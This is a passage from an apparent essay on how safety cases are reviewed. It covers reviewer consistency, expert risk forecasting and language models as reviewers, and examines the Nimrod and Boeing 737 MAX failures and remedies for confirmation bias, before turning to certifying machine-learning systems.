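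The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group accepts that a reviewer can always, in theory, undercut an argument that is not strictly deductive, and says that reviewers need some judgement about how far to pursue such objections. It sets no pass mark for coverage, directness or the other four criteria. Its method makes reviewers less likely to forget to look for something, but they still have to decide how much an objection matters.

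### Long documents and less informed readers

Real safety cases are much larger than the shuttle example. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each page and half an hour on each supporting document would need about 240 hours, or six working weeks, just to read it all once.

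Reviewers can spend much of that time finding the argument. According to the GSN standard, they too often have to perform "industrial archaeology" to uncover it. Their first rounds of comments may then address presentation and leave the reasoning unexamined. Authors also skip steps that seem obvious to them, and reviewers usually know the system less well. Only someone who knows the field well is likely to notice that a case leaves something out.

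The people who know the most tend to work for the developer. The standard recommends that they review the case too, noting that those who know a system best are often the hardest to convince. It suggests that they imagine being responsible for acceptance and ask what they would find unconvincing. It also suggests involving the accepting authority early, although a developer can usually hope for no more than a "non-negative" response, meaning that the authority has seen no serious flaw so far. Both suggestions seem sensible, but a developer's employee has more reason than an outsider to find the case convincing.

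For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues asked people who work with safety cases about these difficulties. They invited 39 practitioners and six academics, and nine agreed to take part, including two assessors from an American federal certifying agency. They interviewed each participant for 45 to 60 minutes, then asked them to rate the importance of the benefits and difficulties they had mentioned from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

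The participants rated the difficulty of navigating large cases as the most important problem. They gave two benefits, better communication and more rigorous thinking about safety, an average rating of 3.86 each. One of the federal assessors described a safety case as a way to present a design to "somebody who doesn't know anything about it". Some participants worried that a manufacturer could leave out awkward matters, a concern close to the engineer Nancy Leveson's objection that safety cases encourage confirmation bias.

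The interviews are useful for learning what reviewers find hard, but they cannot show how well reviewers find faults. For example, the two assessors said that cases made with commercial tools were usually easier to review, but an easier review might catch no more faults. The sample is also small and was drawn from the researchers' contacts and people at software safety events, so it may over-represent people who already like safety cases.

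### Two reviewers and three safety cases

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) reports a more direct test. Two members of the team separately read the same three real safety cases and marked any reasoning they thought was faulty. They then compared their comments and agreed on which ones identified real fallacies.

The team had found eight public safety arguments and chose three that a reader without specialist knowledge could follow. Two came from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. One concerned a plan to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them, and the other was a preliminary study of a single safety case for all of EUROCONTROL's airspace. The reviewers read only the GSN parts of these two, which were nine and two pages long respectively. The third case, 22 pages long, argued that a clay formation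 in Switzerland could safely hold radioactive waste for at least ten million years.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Different faults in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 3, one later withdrawn | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The reviewers found 45 different faults across the three cases, but both found only eight of them. Part of the gap arose because the vertical separation case repeated one bad inference, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few times while reviewer B marked every instance. But the reviewers also found 13 faults in other categories in the same case, and had none of those in common. For instance, each found two examples of ambiguous or misleading language, but in different places.

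The faults were not trivial. In the vertical separation case, four premises supported the claim that there was enough direct evidence that the flight crew training design was valid. Three of them were only claims that somebody had specified various aspects of the training, which does not show that the design was good. Both reviewers noticed that the whole-airspace study inferred the safety of the whole from the safety of each region without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft to a colleague in the next region.

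We can also use these figures to estimate roughly how many faults both reviewers missed, though Greenwell and colleagues do not. In the whole-airspace study, reviewer A found four of the eight faults that reviewer B found. If A found about half of all the faults, then A's ten suggest a total of about 20. The two reviewers together found 14, so both would have missed about six. The numbers are very small, and the method assumes that all faults are equally easy to see. If some are harder to see, as seems likely, the true number missed is probably higher.

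Still, the reviewers could agree on whether something was a fault once one of them had pointed it out. They even agreed to withdraw Reviewer A's finding that a passage in the waste case was "arguing from ignorance", which means supporting a claim merely by saying there is no evidence against it. The shuttle's developer would commit this fallacy by writing that the hazard list is complete because nobody knows of any other hazards. It would not be a fallacy if the developer had searched thoroughly and found nothing more, so a reviewer has to judge how good the search was.

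The team then produced a list of 33 such fallacies, in eight groups, for safety engineers with no training in logic. They left out fallacies of formal deduction because a machine can check deductions. They planned controlled trials with students and professional engineers to see whether the list helped reviewers.

This study is the best evidence here on how consistent reviewers are, but it is limited. It had only two reviewers, both of whom co-wrote the study, and they looked for fallacies rather than deciding whether to accept the cases. Greenwell and colleagues say they used two reviewers to find more faults, not to measure consistency. Neither the study nor the interviews by Cheng and colleagues show how often qualified assessors with the same case and evidence would reach the same verdict. A regulator would need to know that before relying on a single assessor. For now, a second reviewer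 is worth having, because in each of the two EUROCONTROL cases the pair found at least 40 per cent more faults than either reviewer alone.

### Experts as forecasters of accidents

Reviewers also have to judge how likely things are, for example whether a serious injury once in a hundred years is a believable estimate for the shuttle. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) reviewed evidence from several disciplines on how well experts do this. They distinguish between accuracy, certainty and calibration. If a jar holds 250 marbles, a guess of 240 is more accurate than 230. A range of 240 to 260 is more certain than 200 to 300. Somebody who gives many ranges, each with 90 per cent confidence, is well calibrated if about 90 per cent of them contain the true number.

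Experts may estimate better than lay people because they have more information, understand the causes involved, or are better at forecasting in general. Extra information helps little with major accidents, because there have been too few similar ones to learn from. In one experiment, insurance underwriters estimated death rates only slightly better than lay people did, even though they regularly saw such data at work. According to Rae and Alexander, experts lose their advantage when nobody yet knows the answer. Experts still give narrower ranges than lay people in such cases, which makes them overconfident.

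Experience does not correct this unless people find out how accurate their judgements were. If an assessor estimates that the shuttle will seriously injure someone once in a hundred years, nobody can check the estimate during the assessor's career. Rae and Alexander conclude that when a failure rate is too low to demonstrate, an expert's estimate of it is in practice an endorsement of the design and the process behind it, even though it looks like a measurement. This agrees with Downer's view that aviation regulators judge the people who build aircraft.

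The direct evidence on how accurately experts judge risk is poor. In an influential early set of studies by Paul Slovic and colleagues, the "experts" included a geographer, a lawyer and a biochemist. In 2001, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed eight other studies that compared experts with lay people, and found that none showed whether the experts' estimates of risk were accurate. At most, the studies showed that the two groups gave different answers, which differences in age, sex or education could explain. The experts also disagreed among themselves, which suggests that many of them were wrong.

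Rae and Alexander are more hopeful about experts who understand the causes. Engineers can calculate how a loaded beam will bend or how a fire will spread, and their advantage is greatest when the calculation depends on a few physical laws from one field. So the hospital has good reason to trust an engineer's estimate of the shuttle's stopping distance, but much less reason to trust the same engineer's estimate of how often patients will step out while looking at their phones. The forecaster J. Scott Armstrong disagrees. He thinks a little knowledge of a subject improves accuracy but more adds almost nothing. That is hard to believe about stopping distances, though it may well be true of predicting what patients will do.

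The way people ask for an estimate also affects the answer. Experts who have just estimated one risk tend to put their next estimate too close to the first. If they read ten pages on operator error and one on mechanical failure, they tend to give operator error too much weight. Phrases such as "medium likelihood" mean different things to different people, which is a reason to attach a number to each phrase, as Bloomfield and Rushby do in their scale for confidence. The evidence is mixed on whether dividing a problem into smaller estimates helps. The errors may cancel out, but the division itself may be wrong. This uncertainty also applies to Bloomfield and Rushby's newer method, which depends on many small estimates.

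### When several opinions help

Averaging the estimates of several experts is safer than choosing one expert at random. If *n* experts give estimates *x*₁ to *x*ₙ of a true value *t*, and *x̄* is their average, then

|*x̄* − *t*| ≤ (|*x*₁ − *t*| + … + |*x*ₙ − *t*|) / *n*

When several reviewers estimate a number, the error of their average guess is never greater than the average of their individual errors. Suppose ambulances reverse across the shuttle's route ten times a day, and three reviewers guess 4, 8 and 18. Their errors are 6, 2 and 8, or 5.3 on average, but the average of their guesses is exactly 10. If they instead guess 2, 4 and 6, all too low, their average guess is 4, which is wrong by 6, the same as their average error. Averaging gains nothing when everyone is wrong in the same direction, and reviewers who have read the same optimistic safety case may well all guess too low.

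In their article, Rae and Alexander favour simple ways of combining expert estimates and find no evidence that complicated ones, such as neural networks or fuzzy logic, do any better. The summary points published with the article are less precise, stating that methods of combining expert estimates do not improve validity.

In the Classical Method, experts first answer test questions whose answers the organiser already knows, and the organiser then gives more weight to the judgements of those who do well. Critics object that the test rewards skill at expressing uncertainty and may not identify the people who know most about the subject. Roger Cooke, who developed the method, replies that it is meant to reward good calibration, and that calibration on the test questions should carry over to the real ones. The two sides were still arguing 25 years after the method first appeared. A regulator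 could test its assessors in a similar way, using old safety cases whose flaws have since come to light, but it would face the same objection.

Discussion works well for problems whose answer is obvious once somebody has said it, and finding a flaw is often such a problem. Once a porter mentions the ambulances, nobody will insist that the hazard list is complete. Similarly, Greenwell's two reviewers noticed different faults but could agree when they compared notes. Discussion can do harm when a group is estimating a risk, because no answer is obvious in this way and the group may simply follow its most confident member. It would therefore make sense for reviewers to read a case separately, so that one person does not steer what the others look at, and then meet to discuss what they found.

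### Language models as reviewers

People have long wanted to automate review because it takes so much time and skill. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) noted that people still reviewed safety arguments by hand, which required expensive expertise. Language models, which can process ordinary prose, offer a new way to automate this work.

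Yu and colleagues had four large language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) review assurance cases according to Kelly's four stages. They converted five published GSN cases into structured text, including one for a pain-relief pump and one for part of a self-driving system. They used one case as a worked example and had the models review the other four. Each model reviewed each case one stage at a time, with three kinds of instruction and five repetitions, which gave 960 reviews.

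The simplest instructions described the stage and asked for a review. The fuller ones also set out the steps and told the model to write its findings in a fixed form, such as

`Issue(E, D)`
`Description(I(n), E, ID)`
`Suggest(I(n), E, Sg)`

Here `E` is the label of a box in the diagram and `D` is its text. `I(n)` is the problem's number, `ID` is its description and `Sg` is the proposed remedy. The fourth stage used a similar rule to record defeaters. The fullest instructions also included the worked example with a human review.

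There was no agreed list of the faults in these cases, so the researchers could not count how many the models found. Instead, one of them scored every review, after two had worked out common guidelines on a sample. They scored informativeness (how concretely the model explained its findings), coherence (how free the review was of invented or nonsensical statements) and usefulness to somebody working on the case. The scale ran from 1, the best, to 5, the worst. With the fullest instructions, the average scores over the four stages were:

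| Model | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The overall scores were worse with the simplest instructions, between 2.9 and 3.6. Even at their best, the models were much better at giving detail than at making it useful. That could mislead a busy reader, because a long and specific list of objections looks like the work of somebody who understands the system.

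The models also rated the cases themselves, from 1 for a perfect case to 5 for a hopeless one. Their averages were all between 2.5 and 3.75, which looks like agreement, but they disagreed about individual reviews. The researchers measured this with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P* is the proportion of pairs of ratings that agree, and *P*ₑ is the proportion that would agree by chance. If the models agreed 35 per cent of the time and chance would give 40 per cent, κ would be −0.05/0.60, or about −0.08. Perfect agreement gives 1. The actual values lay between −0.16 and 0.15, so the models agreed about as often as they would by chance. This measure is harsh because it treats a 2 and a 3 as being as different as a 1 and a 5. But a developer whose case got a 2 from one model and a 4 from another would learn little from either number.

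The pump's safety case contained an unsupported claim that the design dealt with the danger of an overdose. DeepSeek-R1 flagged this and suggested adding test results or clinical data. The case also had two claims labelled G3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both lacked support when only one did. All four models sometimes missed unsupported claims and sometimes invented things. They also objected to references to outside documents, which the researchers had not given them. Human reviewers would have trouble with missing documents too, but they could ask for them.

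The models generally scored best on checking the form of the argument. Good performance is least valuable there, because an ordinary program can list every duplicate label without error, while the models sometimes found only about half.

Yu and colleagues conclude that language models can assist human reviewers but cannot replace them, and warn that people may come to rely on the models too much. Their conclusion is reasonable for the models they tested, which date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Developers have since released far more capable ones, so these scores do not show what the best models can do now. Using newer models would not fix the study's other limits. The cases had between 24 and 76 boxes each, far less than 500 pages of text, and without a list of known faults nobody could say how many the models had missed. Yu and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Graydon and Lehman,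 which found that more research was needed to tell whether language models can do this kind of work at all.

### What a better machine would change

If a later model read an entire 500-page safety case and its supporting documents, and found more real faults than the best human assessors with fewer false alarms, that would refute the claim that a person has to read every safety case. People who defend human judgement should admit that this would be a large change.

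Somebody would still have to decide whether to trust the model with a particular case. That would be harder than deciding whether to trust a proof checker with a small core, because people would have to rely mostly on testing the model. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it passes fewer than 1 in 100 bad cases, they would need about 300 cases known to be bad, and the model would have to catch all of them. They could create such cases by planting flaws, but only flaws they had thought of. The hazards that matter most may be ones that nobody has thought of, and accidents are too rare to supply many real examples. The lack of feedback that makes human experts overconfident would also make it hard to find out how good the model was.

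Moving the judgement could still be worthwhile. One careful decision about a reviewing model could cover thousands of safety cases, just as one decision to trust a compiler covers many programs. Judging a reviewer's record may also be easier than judging a nuclear plant.

A more serious challenge is that the judge might not need to be human. Three of the five premises of the argument for human judgement, those about models, deduction and formal procedures, show only that someone or something has to judge, and a sufficiently capable machine could perhaps do that. The case for a human judge rests mainly on the other two premises, about values and authority. A machine could estimate how many deaths a second sensor would prevent, and could even argue well about whether the sensor was worth its cost. But that would not mean patients had given it the right to decide what risk they should bear.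 A legislature could grant a machine that right, but acceptance would then rest on the judgement of the people who granted it.

Relying on one model, even a very good one, would also make mistakes more alike across reviews. Greenwell's two reviewers missed different things, so each caught some of what the other missed. If every regulator used the same model and it tended to overlook reversing vehicles, it could miss that hazard at every hospital. Using several models would help only if they missed different things, and someone would have to check that before relying on them.

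## When review fails to catch a bad safety case

Human reviewers can also all miss the same hazard, sometimes because none of them has read the safety case properly, as happened with the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. Review of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner failed mainly because the regulator did not know things that Boeing's staff knew. The MAX had no safety case in the strict sense, since American regulators certify airliners against detailed rules, but Boeing still had to give reasons for thinking it safe, and someone had to judge those reasons.

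### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the wider causes. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) explains that the crew could not have controlled the fire because it broke out in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

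The UK government published his report as *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. Its executive summary, which Parallel Project Training reposted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the fire to three design changes. The manufacturers fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969, extended it to feed a cooling system in about 1979, and added permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989. Fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on the duct.

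Work on the Nimrod's safety case began in 2001, before new regulations in September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. BAE Systems, which had taken over the original manufacturers, carried out the first two phases. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the Ministry of Defence group that looked after the aircraft, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. According to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, which quotes the Review, the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

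BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". These groups overlapped, since Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, was in both, so between 40 and 70 per cent of the hazards had unfinished work. For many of them, the company had written only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and "deliberately did not disclose" how much it had left undone.

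The people at those meetings could have found out by reading the reports. The project team put a relatively junior person in charge without adequate supervision, did not read the reports carefully and did not properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and signed off the work without reading any of the reports. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

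There were two more chances to catch the mistake. The project team went through the outstanding hazards itself after the handover and rated H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004, about four months before work on the safety case ended, the duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

BAE Systems responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This is strictly true, since most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could study it and the Review's own findings on the cause are probabilistic. But it does not excuse the safety case, which failed to assess a catastrophic fire hazard properly, whatever caused this particular fire.

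The first failure was that reviewers did not read the safety case properly. QinetiQ also failed to act independently, although it was a separate company with the word "independent" in its role. Its customer was the project team, and its representatives did not ask the questions that would have made them useful. Nobody challenged the case much because almost everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was "safe anyway" and that the safety case was paperwork. In his 2013 speech, Haddon-Cave adds that the ministry rewarded people for conforming and had so many safety committees that it was hard to tell who was responsible for anything. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods at RAF Kinloss took no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

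A more formal argument would have helped with part of this. In a tool like Clarissa, the open hazards would have left the top claim unsupported, and BAE Systems would have found it harder to present the work as complete. A simple list of hazards with a column for "finished" would have done nearly as well if someone had checked it. Neither would have caught the project team's later mistake of calling H73 tolerable. The argument would then have been valid but based on a false premise, so a check of its logic would have passed it.

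Haddon-Cave has seen GSN charts several yards long and warns of "a false comfort in complexity". He also thinks that a chart whose top goal is to show that the system is safe can become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. The software moved part of the tail to push the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for that angle, so one faulty sensor could activate it repeatedly.

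Boeing assumed that if this happened, the pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. It therefore classed the failure as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", which made it easier to justify relying on one sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the assumption in recommendations issued in September 2019. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but it had not simulated the sensor fault that would cause this movement. On the real flights, the bad sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The crews had to work out what was wrong while this was happening, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

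Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work. The FAA had authorised a unit inside the company to make findings on its behalf, a later form of the delegation that Downer described. In October 2019, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators reported that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees who were acting for the FAA. In their final report of September 2020, the majority staff of the US House transportation committee cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39 per cent of respondents in this role had perceived such pressure.

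The committee's report also describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. The investigators found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this, although some of the employees acting for the FAA knew.

Boeing then made MCAS more powerful. An early version moved the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees and worked only at high speed. The final version could move it by up to 2.5 degrees at a time and also worked at low speed. In 2016, the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, without knowing about this change. In a 2021 settlement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him in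 2022.

In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It had already warned pilots about the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash happened three months after the estimate.

The main failures here were of independence and authority. FAA engineers could not have found the simulator result by reading more carefully, because nobody had sent it to them. The employees who knew about it worked for the company that would have had to pay for a redesign. The FAA had the legal power to refuse, but before the first crash it did not know enough to use that power, and afterwards it judged that a warning was enough for the time being.

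A formal argument would probably have helped more with the MAX than with the Nimrod, though still not enough. Boeing would have had to state, as a premise, that pilots respond within four seconds, and to show that both the "major" rating and the single sensor depended on it. A specialist in how pilots behave could then have asked where the four seconds came from. It would also have linked the evidence to a particular version of MCAS, so that the change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees left a visible gap in the evidence. But someone at Boeing would have had to enter the change, and a proof checker would have accepted the four-second premise.

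### Looking for support and not for danger

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks safety cases make such failures more likely. People who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook evidence that it is not. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists this confirmation bias with two other problems Leveson identifies: companies often write the case after finishing the design, when a newly discovered danger is expensive to fix, and often treat it as paperwork.

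The bias can pass from the author to the reviewer. If the hospital shuttle's developer lists twelve hazards and explains how the design deals with each, a reviewer will naturally check the twelve explanations. To notice a hazard missing from the list, the reviewer has to look beyond the document and think about the hospital itself.

The Nimrod fits Leveson's description almost perfectly. The MAX fits the part about bias, but it is evidence against blaming safety cases in particular, because Boeing was working under the older, prescriptive regime. A company that has to show compliance with a rule can be just as selective in looking for favourable evidence as one that has to argue for safety. The bias seems to depend more on who makes the assessment, and what they stand to lose from a bad result, than on the form of the document.

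Sandom (2011) proposes in *Safety Assurance* that engineers treat a safety claim as a tentative hypothesis until people have tried hard to prove it false. He cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote that a storm could cut off a nuclear plant's outside power and also disable its emergency generators. A tsunami did much the same to the Fukushima plant in Japan in 2011. Sandom admits that this example involves some hindsight. It would also help to know how many equally alarming predictions have not come true, since a reviewer can't investigate every such prediction.

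Some safety work cannot reveal problems with a system. In 2014, Andrew Rae and several colleagues introduced the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that give people more confidence than the activities' findings about the system can justify. One way to look for it is to ask, before an activity starts, what result would make anyone change the design. It is hard to think of such a result for the Nimrod sign-off meeting, because people were ready to approve reports they had not read.

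Boeing's 2012 simulator session was different because it did reveal a problem, but the finding did not reach anyone at the FAA who could act on it. An activity that can find danger is therefore useful only if its findings reach someone with both the power and the motive to respond.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, researchers at the University of York, where GSN originated, have spent years developing the safety case method. In *Safety Cases*, they reply to its critics. They reject some criticisms because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that developers only ever produce safety cases at the end of development, but they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. They also concede that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, consisting largely of interviews and of success stories from big projects that amount to detailed anecdotes.

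Their main reply is that almost no safety activity has good evidence behind it, so critics should instead ask whether safety cases do better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances. They point out that a safety case is very unlikely to have no effect, because at the least it uses money the company could have spent on other safety work. To find out what the effect is, they want researchers to watch how engineers use safety cases in practice and to compare rival explanations of how they help or harm.

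One possible explanation is that writing a safety case makes engineers understand their system better. If so, a company that pays consultants to write the case, or has software generate it, could get the document but lose most of the benefit. This would explain why the Nimrod project team gained so little from the £400,000 it spent on its safety case. Haddon-Cave wrote that the team had "outsourced its thinking".

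The reply about timing is only partly convincing. Developers can write a safety case early for a new system, but the Nimrod had been flying for three decades before anyone required one. For old systems like this, John McDermid and Tim Kelly of York advised against trying to reconstruct the safety case the system should have had from the start. Haddon-Cave reports that they would rather the writers looked for hazards and inadequate controls, and argued that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe.

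Hawkins has since turned the replies into a method. He thinks existing notations are good enough but the process needs to change. The developer writes one level of the argument about risk, asks how each claim could be false, decides what to do about each challenge, and does it before starting the next level. An independent review follows when the case is ready, and the developer keeps the case up to date once the system is in use.

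The shuttle's developer might write that the detector picks up pedestrians in time for the shuttle to stop, and then ask when it would fail to. If the answer is heavy rain, the developer can collect recordings in the rain or decide that the shuttle will not run in it. Either is still fairly easy at that stage.

Hawkins also separates the argument about risk from the arguments for trusting it, such as those about staff competence, and from those about how people will operate the system. Everything in the main argument must concern the causes of hazards. This should make it harder to hide a hazard that has not been fully addressed among hundreds of pages about procedures.

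The method deals well with the complaint that safety cases come too late, because the challenges arise while the design can still change. It does less to counter confirmation bias, because until the independent review, the people who raise the challenges can be the same people who wrote the claims. A team that believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" could have followed every step and found little to worry about. Hawkins illustrates the method with a simplified insulin pump, which makes the steps clear but does not test whether they catch more dangers than ordinary practice.

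### Remedies and the evidence for them

An obvious remedy for confirmation bias is to assign someone to show that the system is unsafe. In 2013 Haddon-Cave defended "Mr Awkward at the back of the room", who asks difficult questions when a meeting is going smoothly. His report recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. The name did not last in his own field, where military regulators still use the term "Air System Safety Case".

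In an article that Haddon-Cave recommends, Kelly complains that the skills needed to challenge a safety case are too often missing. An appointed critic who lacks them may raise only minor objections that the developer can easily answer, which may leave everyone more confident than before. No trial seems to have compared appointed critics with ordinary reviewers on real safety cases.

There is better evidence for changing who chooses and pays the reviewer, though it comes from pollution control. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 on a two-year experiment with several hundred of these plants. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people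 repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants reduced their emissions.

That is a strong result, but it does not transfer easily to safety cases. The experiment changed several things at once, so separate payment may explain only part of the result. The repeated measurements may also have mattered a great deal, and they were possible because a second team could measure the same chimney, whereas nobody can measure whether a hazard list is complete. A regulator could still have a second assessor re-examine a random sample of accepted cases and check whether the first assessor had read them.

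After the MAX crashes, Congress kept delegation but tightened it. A December 2020 law gave the FAA more say over which company employees may act on its behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information. These changes address what went wrong with MCAS fairly directly, but the manufacturer still pays the employees who act for the FAA.

Asking reviewers for their own verdicts before they meet would take very little effort. Haddon-Cave warns that consensus can give false comfort, and the Nimrod handover is a good example. If everyone at the meeting had first been required to write down which hazards remained open and whether that was acceptable, QinetiQ's representative would have had to read the reports or admit to not having read them. The evidence for this remedy is indirect, and is mainly that the findings of Greenwell's two reviewers overlapped so little.

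Publishing safety cases would open them to readers the developer did not choose. Some of the most useful readers may already work inside the organisation. At Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, senior executives said they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions to safety cases were. Haddon-Cave quotes this evidence, along with a former railway inspector's complaint that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. A military safety case may have to be kept from the public, but secrecy was no reason to keep the Nimrod's from the engineers at Kinloss.

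Publishing safety cases would also help researchers, since Habli and colleagues say the shortage of public examples is one obstacle to finding out whether safety cases work. But companies would want to protect trade secrets, and authors who expect hostile readers may admit to fewer doubts. No study seems to have compared published cases with confidential ones.

The remedy Britain has tried most seriously is to make a named person answer for the decision. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement from December 2009, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including an independent military regulator and a new system of "duty holders". Under the UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on military air safety cases, the duty holder, or an accountable manager in some organisations, must confirm that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable and that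 any remaining risk is tolerable. Only that person can decide what "acceptably safe" means for the aircraft. The manual includes an example argument drawn in PowerPoint, but advises that the intellectual rigour behind a diagram matters more than the diagram.

Naming a duty holder deals with the problem of too many committees, because that person can no longer assume that someone else has done the thinking. The duty holder also needs the time and knowledge to understand the case, and enough power to keep aircraft on the ground when commanders want them to fly. Without these, naming a duty holder mainly determines in advance who will be blamed.

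The results so far are mixed. Nearly ten years after the Review, some of the old habits had survived. Britain had set up the Military Aviation Authority as a regulator after the Review, and the Authority's *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019) says that people had used the term "safety case" inconsistently, which could lead to confused and ineffective safety management. It adds that the work often still centred on equipment and that the ministry's equipment organisation often still led it.

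*Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, by the British aviation consultancy Aerossurance, describes a more worrying episode from 2016, when the RAF grounded its six Sentry radar aircraft after a routine inspection found serious wiring faults. At a seminar the following year, engineers discussed the fleet's continued use of a type of insulation that had helped to spread a fatal fire on a Swissair airliner in 1998. Aerossurance says this makes one question how much progress there had been since the Nimrod was lost in 2006. That doubt is reasonable, but the RAF did ground the Sentries before anyone died, which it had not done with the Nimrod.

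Leveson's preferred model is SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that began after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with everyone on board. It applies to the parts of a submarine that keep water out or help it to surface in an emergency, and it divides authority so that the managers responsible for cost and schedule cannot approve their own technical compromises. The Navy has lost only one submarine at sea since then, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. The record is impressive, but submarine design and training also improved over the same decades, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much of the record is due to SUBSAFE.

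## Certifying systems that learn from data

An attentive reader could have spotted the Nimrod's fire risk in its list of hazards, where BAE Systems had left the entry open. Reviewers of the hospital shuttle's pedestrian detector can learn less by reading. Training has set millions of numbers inside the detector, and nobody can tell from them whether it will detect a child beside a parked van. Reviewers have to rely on indirect evidence and judge how far it applies.

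### Data in place of a specification

In conventional development, engineers refine requirements into a specification, then a design, then code, and they record which requirement each part serves. This record, called traceability, lets a reviewer find out why any piece of code is there. Training breaks this traceability, according to Goodloe, who works on software assurance at NASA. Engineers choose the examples and some settings, and an algorithm then adjusts the network until its answers fit the examples. The ordinary code that runs a pedestrian detector is still traceable, but almost the same code would run a hummingbird detector, because the difference between the two comes from the training data.

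Measures of thorough testing also lose much of their meaning for neural networks. For the most critical aircraft software, tests have to exercise every possible outcome of every decision in the code, but a neural network contains few such decisions. Some researchers instead count how many of its artificial neurons the tests activate. Goodloe considers that target easy to reach and not very meaningful.

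The data therefore have to serve as the specification, and they make a poor one. They give the right answer only for the recorded pictures, and people had to decide what those answers were. If the staff who labelled the shuttle's pictures did not count somebody lying on the ground as a pedestrian, the detector will learn to ignore such people, and a test with the same labels will not reveal the error. To catch it, a reviewer has to ask what the labels should have been.

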